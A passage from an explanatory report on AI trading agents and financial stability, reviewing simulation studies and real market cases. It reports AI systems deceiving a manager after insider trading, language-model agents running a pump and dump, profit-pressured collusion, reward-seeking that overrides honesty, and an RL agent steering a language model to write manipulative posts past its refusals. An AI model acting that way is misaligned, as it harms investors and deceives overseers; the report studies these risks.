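Even the small effect on prices may not carry over to real markets. The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. At one trade per second, that would take about two and a half to 6,500 years of London trading. Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't need to train in the real market, since hedge funds often train execution software in simulated markets first.

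A trading firm can't train its agent alongside its competitors' private software. The best evidence on how agents behave with rivals they didn't train with comes from agents that set product prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained pairs of Q-learning agents for 2 million steps, turned learning off, and then matched agents from different pairs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 for the original pairs to 0.134 for the new ones. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, agents with new partners learned to coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands more periods, during which real firms would have been giving up profit.

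Price-trigger trading looks vulnerable to the same problem, since it needs both agents to react to the same price signals. Over-cautious trading should be more likely to persist when agents change partners, because each agent keeps its mistaken estimates. But it is more open to the criticism that better learners wouldn't make the mistake. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the pricing research, reports that Q-learning agents don't collude if they explore enough, and finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

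More advanced algorithms don't necessarily compete harder, though. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a method that can choose any price instead of picking from a short list. Its agents could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, which is less than two London trading days at one decision per second. In 36% of the simulations, the agents had also learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting for one period unprofitable. But demand in Frick's market was fixed and predictable, so the study doesn't show whether a better algorithm would avoid the errors that noise causes in Dou and colleagues' high-noise market.

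Another objection is that the agents are too alike. Dou and colleagues also tried speculators with different learning rates and report that their results held across reasonable settings. Pairing different kinds of agents may disrupt collusion more than varying their learning rates. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learning seller with one built on a language model, and the two never settled on stable high prices. But real trading firms may not be very diverse. Hall expected them to copy whichever design worked best, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model could share errors.

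Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues' paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: agents hold back to raise their joint profits, even though each could gain by not doing so. The word matters legally because courts usually look for communication or intent, but other investors get the same prices whichever word is used.

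Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argued that these experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. This is true of Q-learning, but it only partly answers the objection, since the same algorithm can still learn a different policy if the traders around it are different.

### Agents that create bubbles together

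A follow-up project by the same three economists comes much closer to what the Bank of England warned about. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where speculators trade with investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and with value traders who have limited ability to correct prices. The speculators' software has a planning module, so it can take account of how its trades today will change the market later.

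When the trend followers were numerous or responsive enough, the agents learned to trade in the same direction, create a bubble and then unwind their positions together. For example, good news might raise a share's fair value from £100 to £101. The agents buy heavily, trend followers join in, and the price reaches £103. The agents then sell above £101, largely to trend followers. They can do the reverse after bad news, pushing the price below fair value and then buying back cheaply.

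Coordinating this is harder than jointly holding back. Once the price reaches £103, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others. If an agent doesn't buy at the start, there may be no bubble, and the others then have little means of punishing it. Dou reports that the agents overcame both problems without communicating, using a more complicated form of price trigger.

Mizuta's single AI trader had already learned to exploit trend followers. Here several agents did so together, in a market with random news and learning rivals. In Goldstein's account of the results, the agents amplified a rise in fundamental value, so the results are stronger evidence that agents can amplify a price move than that they can start a crisis without a change in fundamentals. The agents also earned money from a rise and fall that they could time, which doesn't show that they would earn more whenever volatility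 increases.

The result depends on the trend followers not learning. If they lost money in every bubble, some would change strategy and others would run out of money. Real trend followers have survived for decades, but in markets where they did not face several agents trained specifically to exploit them.

### Agents that join an attack or a run

In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024), each speculator chooses whether to attack the market, as traders do when they bet against a currency. The payoff depends partly on how many others attack. If everyone knows how valuable a successful attack would be, theory allows either a crisis or calm. In an earlier experiment that Yang cites, people ended up in a crisis only 12% of the time. Yang's Q-learning agents could settle on a crisis even with no information about the economy.

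When information was poor, the agents attacked more often than people did, apparently because they overestimated how often others would attack. Slower, more careful learning made attacks more likely, so longer training wouldn't necessarily reduce them. But the agents didn't have to discover how to attack or work out which trades would bring down a market. When information was accurate, they sometimes attacked even though they could expect to lose money.

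Agents can also make a crisis worse while trying to avoid losses. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports an experiment in which Q-learning investors could either stay invested, at some risk of losing all their money, or withdraw a small but certain amount. Each default made the agents value staying invested less, so they withdrew too often. Dou and colleagues found a similar error in noisy markets, where one bad result made agents avoid heavy trading. Investors who withdraw from a fund, however, can force it to sell assets.

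## Experiments with trading agents built on language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. A developer can turn one into a trader by writing software that sends it prices, news and its current holdings, and converts its replies into orders.

An agent built on a language model may never have practised trading, but it has been trained on text about trading. A Q-learning agent would have to trade through a 3% fall to discover that the leveraged fund must then sell £27 million of bonds. A language model given a news report that states the fund's borrowing limit could calculate the sale before placing an order. This advantage is greatest for crises because they are rare.

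The model's training text also covers market abuse law, so it may recognise a plan as manipulation and refuse to carry it out. Training to predict text also doesn't reward the model for trading profit. Experiments therefore need to test what language models tend to do as traders, as well as what they can do.

### Following instructions at a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market for agents running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Each agent received a short description of its role, such as value investor, market maker or speculator. Each round, the share paid an average dividend of $1.40 and cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. The agents placed sensible orders, but they kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concluded that language models do not inherently maximise profit. A trading firm would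 presumably instruct its agent to make money, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

The agents' trading raised the price towards $28 when it started at $14, but when it started at $56, it stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. The difference could reflect a tendency to sustain bubbles, or it could have arisen because Lopez-Lira gave two of the eight agents an optimistic outlook and none a pessimistic one.

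In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira describes a run in which two "influencers" were assigned to manipulate the price through messages to the other agents. Four other agents were inclined to follow the crowd, two were value investors and one was a contrarian. The influencers posted that the share looked cheap at $28, and the price rose to $30.80. They then posted that the share was too expensive, and the price fell back. This is a pump and dump, in which someone talks up an asset they own and then sells it.

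The agents also recorded private reasons for their messages. One influencer wrote that it wanted to drive the price down. A crowd-follower wrote that it wanted to encourage buying, which could push the price up, although manipulation wasn't part of its role. This was a single run of five rounds. It shows that the models knew how a pump and dump works, but it doesn't show that they would choose one to make money.

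Lopez-Lira's simulator also supports loans, margin calls and forced sales, which the markets in the reinforcement learning experiments lacked. None of the reported scenarios tests whether an agent told to make money would try to trigger a rival's forced sale.

### Breaking rules for profit

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) ran the best-known early experiment in which a language model broke the rules as a trader. GPT-4 played an automated trading system at a fictional firm. While under pressure to improve its results, it received an insider tip, and it had been told that management would not approve of trading on such information. GPT-4 often made the trade anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager, though it had not been instructed to do either.

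This experiment tested the use of secret information rather than attempts to move a price, and it used GPT-4, which is now very old. It also relied on one carefully written story. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rebuilds the scenario in 24 versions that vary the payoff and the details about the person who receives the report. This should make it easier to tell whether a model's lies depend on the expected gain or on the wording of a particular story.

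Later models can be much stricter about open requests to cheat. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design manipulative trading in a simulator, and it refused in all 240 rounds. But the study used only one wording, and a firm could ask for profit without mentioning manipulation.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five language models sold metal to five others over 30 rounds. The sellers colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to make more profit, and less under regulatory oversight. A model that doesn't collude in a test without such pressure might therefore do so at a firm that is losing money.

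A firm could go further and train a language model by reinforcement learning on its trading profit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's priorities. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different stages of training and had received no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader, the software that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse.

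Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

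If this carries over to trading, training a model on profit could weaken a separate instruction to avoid disrupting the market. But Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty rather than trading, and the effect works in both directions, since the late version was also the more honest one when it believed honesty scored well. A firm that scored compliance as well as profit might therefore get more compliance. Pursuing a score also doesn't make a crisis profitable, and a firm that only gives instructions to a ready-made model isn't training it on profit.

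### A learning trader that writes posts

A developer can also combine the two kinds of agent. In Byrd's 2025 experiment, a deep reinforcement learning agent did the trading and controlled a small language model, Llama 3.2, which wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the agent looked at its position and the recent order book, then chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares owned or sold short. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a post. Software translated this number into words such as "extremely negative", and Llama wrote a post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst. The agent had no information about what either number meant. Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

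The other trader sampled recent posts about once a minute. A separate model labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the trader assumed that the price would move in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both traded against a replay of real Nasdaq orders in nine securities on five days, with these average results per session:

| | Learning agent | Trader that followed posts |
|---|---|---|
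| Each alone in the market | $518 profit | $11 profit |
| Both in the market, agent not posting | $533 profit | $17 loss |
| Both in the market, agent posting | $803 profit | $20 loss |

Posting raised the agent's average profit by 50% and increased its profit in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to choose a tone for its posts that led the other trader to buy or sell in ways that helped the agent. For example, after the agent chose a very positive tone, Llama wrote that Apple's shares were about to soar and praised the next iPhone. Some posts made little sense, but this didn't matter because the other trader responded only to tone. One post described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened, and another described betting on a fall while waiting for the price to bounce.

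The traders' profits and losses don't fit this explanation very well. The agent made $270 more when it could post, but its supposed victim lost only about $2 more. Nearly all the extra profit came from the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react to the distorted price. Results also varied so much that luck could explain the increase. If the 180 trials in each experiment were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the tone of the posts with the agent's trades would test more directly whether it was manipulating the other trader.

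Byrd also measured these profits on the data the agent had trained on. When the agent traded alone on a later part of the same day, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. The other trader never learned to distrust the posts, and Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can learn to do so.

The design shows a weakness in relying on language models to refuse. The component that chose the strategy had no way to represent fraud. The language model had been trained on text about fraud, but it received only a request for an upbeat or gloomy post, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. Safety training for the language model would not prevent this unless the model also had access to the trades.

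### Less herding, by mistake

Two economists in the Federal Reserve system, Hansen and Lee (2025), found behaviour that could make markets calmer. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, studied herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. They took a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals and repeated it with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the price and the earlier trades, and could buy, sell or do nothing.

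In the two main versions of the experiment, the models followed their own signals in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20%. In these cases, the models traded against the trend.

This independence came partly from an error. In one session, after a series of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, a model with a bad signal bought, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 was worth 30. It ignored the evidence from the earlier sales. If the price correctly reflected those sales, the asset had a 15.5% chance of being worth 100 before the bad signal and only about a 7% chance after it, so the model paid 15.52 for something worth about 7. Agents that make this mistake in a crash would slow the fall at their own expense.

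A firm would want to correct such an expensive mistake. Hansen and Lee tried this by telling the models when following others was the best choice. In the version where prices adjusted slowly to trades, herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions, and average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The models a trading firm would actually use may therefore herd much more than the same models without such guidance.

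The agents in this experiment gained by correctly judging what the asset was worth. They held no options and had no rival to force into selling, so they did not profit from turbulence itself. Even profitable herding therefore differs from what the Bank of England described.

Hansen and Lee also used colours to represent good and bad news. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models performed about as well as before. When the researchers reversed the colours, about a quarter of all decisions were outright errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions clearly explained what each colour meant. All four models are now old, and newer ones may not make this mistake, but the result shows how a familiar association can override an instruction in every agent built on the same model.

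In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a type of market that often produces bubbles when people trade in it. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do. Similar strategies do little harm as long as the agents value the asset correctly.

### One false story, many traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined what happens when the agents are wrong together. They first gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and fair value explained. The remaining parts tended to move together. This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large market, while shared ones don't. If σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, ρ the average correlation between agents and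 N the number of agents, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and about 0.010 for the second term. The variance with 100 agents would be about 0.0002 if they were independent, but about 50 times that with the measured correlation.

Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. If this pattern holds, buying models from several suppliers would offer less protection than regulators might hope. But the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

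The researchers then put language models in a simulated market where the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Other traders placed random orders. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's value. Next, the researchers added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

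Volatility also increased with the share of language models, even when the comments were neutral and prices were more accurate. Part of that increase may be harmless, because a price that responds quickly to a real change in value is also more volatile. The false comments raised volatility further for two of the three models, with a smaller effect on Sonnet. However, the test was harsh because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and instructed the agents to use the lower estimate. A real firm could check such a claim against other sources.

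Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that a single fake headline crashed their simulated market in every run with 400 agents. In another test, 400 agents that sold when prices fell nearly doubled a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The second result is less surprising, since selling into a fall usually makes it larger. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes flash crashes and increasingly similar strategies as plausible risks, which is fair given that the evidence comes from simulations.

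In these market tests, the researchers supplied the false information, and no agent learned to spread it for profit. But the results suggest a weakness that would be easier for a rival to find than a fund's borrowing limit. Anyone can pay to use the same public model and privately test thousands of headlines on it until one reliably makes it sell. An agent could then buy put options and publish the headline. It wouldn't know a particular firm's instructions or data, but it might not need to, because the models are similar. Byrd's agent had a much cruder version of this tool, and Ross and colleagues' traders would be a more realistic target for it.

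### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking and research services to central banks, launched an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June 2026. In *Project Logos* (2026), language models acting as portfolio managers will divide money between investments in a simulated market. The researchers will compare them, under controlled conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes the models' decisions more or less alike.

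The project's main concern is that firms relying on the same few models will make similar decisions. A BIS project poster also lists studying amplification under stress and testing ways to change the agents' behaviour. In late August 2026, BIS still described the project as ongoing and had published no results on its project page.

None of Project Logos's stated aims covers an agent that amplifies stress because it expects to profit. The project could show that similar models all sell at once in a crisis, which would be important for financial stability, but not that they did so for profit. To test for deliberate amplification, the researchers would need to vary whether an agent gains from turbulence and see whether its trading changes.

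## What human and rule-based traders have done in real markets

Records of real markets are the best evidence on whether these trades are profitable when the other side has money at stake. They show that people, and software following rules that people wrote, have profited from such trades, but they can't show that a learning agent would find the same opportunities by itself. Researchers can see prices and sometimes orders in these records, but not how a firm built its software, and much of the evidence is more than ten years old.

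### Buying from people in a hurry

A trader who buys from people in a hurry to sell expects the price to recover afterwards. In *Evaporating Liquidity* (2012), Stefan Nagel estimated how the profit from such trades changes with volatility. He used American share prices from 1998 to 2010 to calculate the return from buying shares that had just fallen and selling short those that had just risen. The expected return increased sharply with the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the expected return was far higher than in calm years, even relative to the risk.

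But a trader who already holds such positions tends to lose money when volatility jumps. *Liquidity and Volatility* explains the high average return as compensation for this risk. Suppose a trader keeps £10 million in these positions and normally earns 0.1% a day, or £10,000. Volatility jumps and the positions lose 3%, or £300,000. The trader then earns 0.5% a day, or £50,000, which is £40,000 more than before. The higher return has to last more than seven and a half days for the trader to end up better off than if volatility had not jumped.

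An agent could avoid most of the initial loss by holding little until volatility had risen. It would then have more to gain from a crisis than a dealer who has to quote prices every day. However, Nagel's strategy makes money by buying what others are dumping, which steadies the price.

### Testing the market with small orders

Hall described fast traders who submit small orders to see how the market responds. Clark-Joseph (2012), in *Exploratory Trading*, found evidence of this in futures on the S&P 500 index. The study used American regulators' records of every order in this market, labelled by account, from 17 September to 1 November 2010. The 30 most active fast traders took part in almost 47% of trading. After costs, eight of them made money overall on orders that traded immediately against someone else's waiting order, but all eight lost money on the smallest of these orders.

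On orders for up to 20 contracts, the eight traders earned about $4.14 a contract before costs, but they needed up to $6.37 to break even. On larger orders they earned about $7.80. The small orders made up 61% of the traders' immediate orders but less than 5% of the contracts across all their immediate orders. The small orders cost each trader about $7,150 a day, or roughly 7% of its daily profit.

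Clark-Joseph argues that the traders were paying for information. Whether the next orders in this market will be to buy or to sell is easy to predict, because an immediate order to buy is followed by another about 75% of the time. It is much harder to predict whether that buying will move the price. If other traders quickly replace the contracts that a small order takes, the price will probably stay the same. If they withdraw more of their orders instead, the trader who placed the small order can buy a large quantity, wait for the expected buying to push up the price, and then sell.

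Anyone can see how the market reacts to an order, but trading is anonymous, so only the trader who placed a small test order knows which reaction to look at. The reactions to a trader's own small orders helped explain that trader's later profits on larger orders, but explained little or nothing about anyone else's. In simulated strategies, the information from the tests was worth at least 15% more than the tests cost.

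These eight traders were looking for times when the whole market was thin, which is easier than finding one rival's borrowing limit. A learning agent could plausibly learn to do the same in live trading, because it sees the reaction within about 40 milliseconds and can repeat the test many times a day.

### Detecting a large order

Other fast traders seem to detect a single large investor, although it takes them hours. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) uses the order records of four big institutional investors for 30 Swedish shares between January 2011 and March 2013. The exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade at the time, so the researchers could identify ten large high-frequency firms. The 5,136 orders studied averaged $2.2 million, and the investor split the average order into 156 trades over slightly more than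 four hours.

At first, the fast firms tended to trade against the investor, selling when it bought. If the order went on for more than about seven hours, they started buying too, and bought much more than they had sold. To check that both sides weren't just responding to the same market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld looked at similar periods when none of the four investors was trading. The fast firms' early selling also appeared in those periods, but their later buying did not.

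When the fast firms' trading alongside an order rose by one standard deviation, the investor paid about $4,480 more, or about 0.2% of an average order, and the fast firms made about $850 more before costs. As with Byrd's spoofing agent, the traders who did the harm gained only a small part of what the victim lost.

This resembles predatory trading, but prices mostly stayed up after the investor had finished buying. If buying pressure alone had raised them, they would have fallen back. The fast firms also joined the orders that turned out to be most informative about a share's value. They were taking some of the profit from someone else's research, which is the back-running that Hall described. There is no sign that the investors had to trade.

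van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the fast firms caused the higher costs. They also note that human dealers traded alongside their clients long before high-frequency trading existed. Investors as a group may not even lose. The fast firms may accept small losses at the start of every order to find the few long ones worth following, in which case investors with small orders benefit at the expense of those with large ones.

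### Selling ahead of funds that had to sell

More direct evidence of predation comes from the bond market in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was struggling to meet margin calls. *Do Hedge Funds Profit From Mutual-Fund Distress?* (Chen, Hanson and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier study by Cai, which used records of individual trades in US Treasury bond futures. Cai found that orders from one clearing firm's customers closely matched the trades Long-Term Capital Management was making through the bank Bear Stearns. Market makers traded for their own accounts in the same direction, one or two minutes before those orders.

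Chen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour around American mutual funds between 1994 and 2006. When many investors withdraw money from a fund, the fund has to sell shares. Outsiders can partly predict these sales, because withdrawals tend to follow poor performance and funds publish what they own. Coval and Stafford had already calculated that a trader using only public information could have earned about 10% a year by shorting the shares that distressed funds were likely to sell.

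Hedge funds that both buy and short shares did better when more mutual funds were in distress. In months when distress was one standard deviation higher, they earned 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more. This is a large effect, since they earned an average of 0.7% to 0.8% a month above the interest rate.

Chen and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial. Withdrawals may be higher in volatile months, and volatility may help hedge funds in other ways. The hedge funds might also have profited by buying from the distressed funds, which would have helped those funds. This is less likely because prices took about 18 months to recover from such sales, while the hedge funds' extra profit came at about the same time as the sales.

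Short interest is the fraction of a company's shares that traders have borrowed and sold. It was about 19% above normal just before a quarter in which distressed funds sold the company's shares heavily. The increase was about 32% for small companies and 9% for medium-sized ones, with no clear effect for the largest. The increase built up over roughly six months and reversed after the sales. Some traders were evidently selling ahead of the funds, but the data don't identify them.

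An agent could learn this trade from a replay of past prices, because those prices already reflect the funds' forced sales. It would also need data on the funds' holdings and withdrawals, but it wouldn't need to learn how to cause a sale.

Some traders learn about forced sales from brokers. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2018) identified about 400 episodes between 1999 and 2014 in which an American investment manager sold unusually heavily for at least five days in a row. Prices later recovered, which suggests that the managers needed cash and were not acting on bad news. The managers used 29 brokers on average, and only brokers that handled a large part of the selling were likely to realise that it was forced.

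Those brokers' other clients were more likely to sell the same shares than to buy them, especially the clients who paid the most commission. These clients made about 0.25% more over ten days, and the distressed manager's selling costs rose by about 40%. If selling £100 million of shares would normally cost the manager £500,000 through lower prices, it would cost £700,000 when these clients sold too. The favoured clients also paid higher commissions than usual during the sales, so the brokers seem to have benefited from passing on the news.

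To test whether the manager and the other clients were all reacting to the same bad news, Barbon and colleagues removed episodes that coincided with recessions, earnings announcements or negative press coverage, and the pattern remained. They also studied 27 groups of funds that lost many investors after a trading scandal in 2003. These funds had to sell for reasons unrelated to the companies whose shares they held, and clients of their brokers again sold the same shares on the same days.

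This information passed between people with long-standing business relationships. An agent that sees only an exchange's order book wouldn't have it, but a firm could give its agent whatever brokers tell its staff.

### A predictable seller that attracted buyers

Traders who can predict a large sale don't always exploit the seller. Bessembinder and colleagues tested this with the United States Oil Fund, which tracks the oil price by holding futures. Every month the fund has to sell contracts that are about to expire and buy later ones. It announces the dates in advance and trades mostly within the two minutes used to set the day's official price. By early 2009 it held more than $4.2 billion, and its trades sometimes made up over 15% of the day's volume. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was easy to profit from the fund.

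Individual account records from March 2008 to February 2009 don't support this. On days when the fund traded, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, more orders were waiting in the order book, and more accounts were offering to trade. Some traders sold the expiring contracts beforehand and bought on the day, taking up some of what the fund was selling. Bessembinder and colleagues found little or no evidence of predatory strategies. Trading was still expensive for the fund, which paid about 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, to switch contracts.

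The study period includes the worst months of the financial crisis, so turmoil alone doesn't make traders prey on a predictable seller. But the fund had two advantages that a leveraged bond fund facing a margin call lacks. It was not in distress, and the effect of a trade on the oil price almost disappeared within one to three minutes.

### Citigroup's 18 seconds

The trades in these studies mostly exploited price moves that would have happened anyway, but in August 2004 traders at Citigroup moved the prices themselves.

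By July of that year, the bank's London business had developed software that could quickly trade against every quote on EuroMTS, an electronic platform for dealers in euro-area government bonds. The Financial Express (2005) reported that the bank's traders then built up about €9 billion of bonds, hedged with futures. On 2 August they sold €11.3 billion of bonds on EuroMTS in 18 seconds and another €1.5 billion elsewhere, according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*. They had sold about €3.8 billion more than they owned, and they bought that amount back an hour later.

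The dealers were vulnerable because they had committed to quoting prices for many bonds at once. A dealer who buys one bond from a large seller normally lowers its other quotes before the seller can reach them. Citigroup's software was fast enough to sell at the old prices, so the bank avoided most of the usual price impact of such a large sale. Investment Executive (2005) reported that prices then fell sharply and some dealers temporarily stopped quoting.

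Citigroup made about £10 million on the trade. Britain's regulator at the time took this profit and added a £4 million penalty. It found that the bank had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence and had failed to control its business effectively, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Citigroup £13.9 Million* (2005). It didn't fine the bank for market manipulation. The platform's appeals board decided that Citigroup had broken a rule on fair and professional conduct, in a ruling published by Mondo Visione as *MTS Wise Men Committee* (2005). Citigroup regretted the trade but denied breaching market conduct rules, the Birmingham Post reported.

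People devised this strategy, and the software only carried it out. But an agent with the same access could try selling to two dealers at once, then five, then fifty, and would learn to continue if it made a profit. That profit would not reflect the harm to the market if dealers stopped quoting.

### The flash crash and Navinder Sarao

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was mostly over within about half an hour. In a joint report, the SEC and CFTC traced the fall largely to one investment company, which wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

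This rule could go wrong without anyone deliberately exploiting it. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth and volume doubled to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though there were no more real buyers than before. In one 14-second period near the bottom, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. It began to recover after the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds.

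Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the regulators' records of that day and the three days before it, and found that the high-frequency firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that their software detected the crash and began to exploit it, although their ordinary trading could still have made the fall worse.

Nearly five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house. He had spoofed the market with a customised program that placed large sell orders a few steps away from the best price and moved them with the market so that they were unlikely to trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, alleged that he made about $879,000 on the day of the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to give up about $12.9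 million from several years of trading.

Sarao's guilt doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. The Commission said his orders contributed to an imbalance between buyers and sellers, which was one of the conditions that led to the crash. These orders had made up a large part of the visible supply for more than two hours. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later reconstructed the day from trading records and concluded that the state of the market and the large sell order were enough to explain the crash, and that the spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused it.

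The trader who probably moved the price most was trying to sell at a good price and got a bad one. The other trader was deliberately misleading the market but may have had little effect on the price. Both used programs that followed fixed instructions and had not learned anything.

### The British gilt crisis of 2022

Prices of British government bonds, called gilts, fell sharply after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. Pension funds that had bought long-dated gilts with borrowed money then had to find cash or sell, and their sales pushed prices down further, which forced more sales. Pooled funds shared by some smaller pension schemes had to sell because they could not raise cash from all their investors quickly enough.

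On 28 September, the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts before the programme ended in mid-October. Its staff later estimated that forced selling had accounted for at least half of the fall in prices.

This is strong evidence that forced sales can destabilise a major bond market, but it isn't evidence of predation. The official accounts attribute the spiral to the tax cuts, the pension funds' borrowing and a shortage of buyers. They don't identify firms that sold first in order to buy back from the pension funds. Many investors sold gilts or bet against them, but they had an ordinary reason, since the government's plans implied more borrowing and probably higher interest rates. Others may have sold early because they expected to need cash.

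To show predation, researchers would need to find firms that sold gilts as the pension funds approached their limits and bought them while the funds were selling. Even then, a firm might have traded this way because it first disliked the tax cuts and later decided that gilts had become cheap.

The Bank made the largest well-documented profit by buying gilts from forced sellers and ending the spiral. By January 2023 it had sold them for about £3.8 billion more than it had paid. An agent with enough money could in principle learn to do the same, but few private firms could risk £19 billion on a falling market.

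### Jane Street and Indian index options

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, India's securities regulator accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving share prices to profit from a second position. It alleged that the firm manipulated share indices on days when options on them expired. The regulator's main example was 17 January 2024, when the firm traded the shares in an index of Indian banks.

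According to the regulator, Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index after it had opened much lower. At the same time, the firm used options to bet on a fall, buying puts and selling calls. Later, it says, the firm sold the shares and futures, and the index fell.

| Part of the trade on 17 January 2024 | Result alleged by the regulator |
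|---|---|
| Shares and futures | 0.62 billion rupees lost |
| Index options | 7.35 billion rupees gained |
| Total | 6.73 billion rupees gained |

The gain on the options was about twelve times the loss on the shares. Kumar and Seppi analysed this incentive for cash-settled futures. The market was vulnerable because trading in the options was hundreds of times larger than trading in the underlying shares, so a firm could move the index with far less money than it could bet on the result. The alleged victims were other options traders, many of them individuals, who took the index as a fair guide to what their options were worth.

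Jane Street rejected the accusations and told its staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage. When options imply a higher index than share prices do, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, bet against the index through options, and wait for the gap to close. This too would involve buying shares and puts on the same morning.

The sizes of the two positions are harder to explain as arbitrage. According to the regulator, the options position was equivalent to about 321 billion rupees of shares, over seven times the amount Jane Street had bought. In a simple arbitrage, the two sides would be about the same size, so the trader would profit from the price gap closing and not from a fall in the index. The firm could have had other reasons for the larger position, such as a genuine belief that the index would fall, but then the trade was not only arbitrage.

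The regulator barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million, of allegedly unlawful gains. The firm deposited the money in July 2025, and the regulator lifted the ban. In September Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, complaining that the regulator had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. The July order was interim, so its account of the trades is an allegation.

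If the allegations are correct, the firm profited from a rise and fall that it had timed, not from volatility in general. The regulator described a deliberate strategy and did not allege that software had discovered it. But a learning agent making the same trades would have received a reward of 6.73 billion rupees if it were rewarded for its combined profit on shares and options, and a penalty of 0.62 billion if it were rewarded only for its share trades.

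### Why a learning agent would be hard to identify

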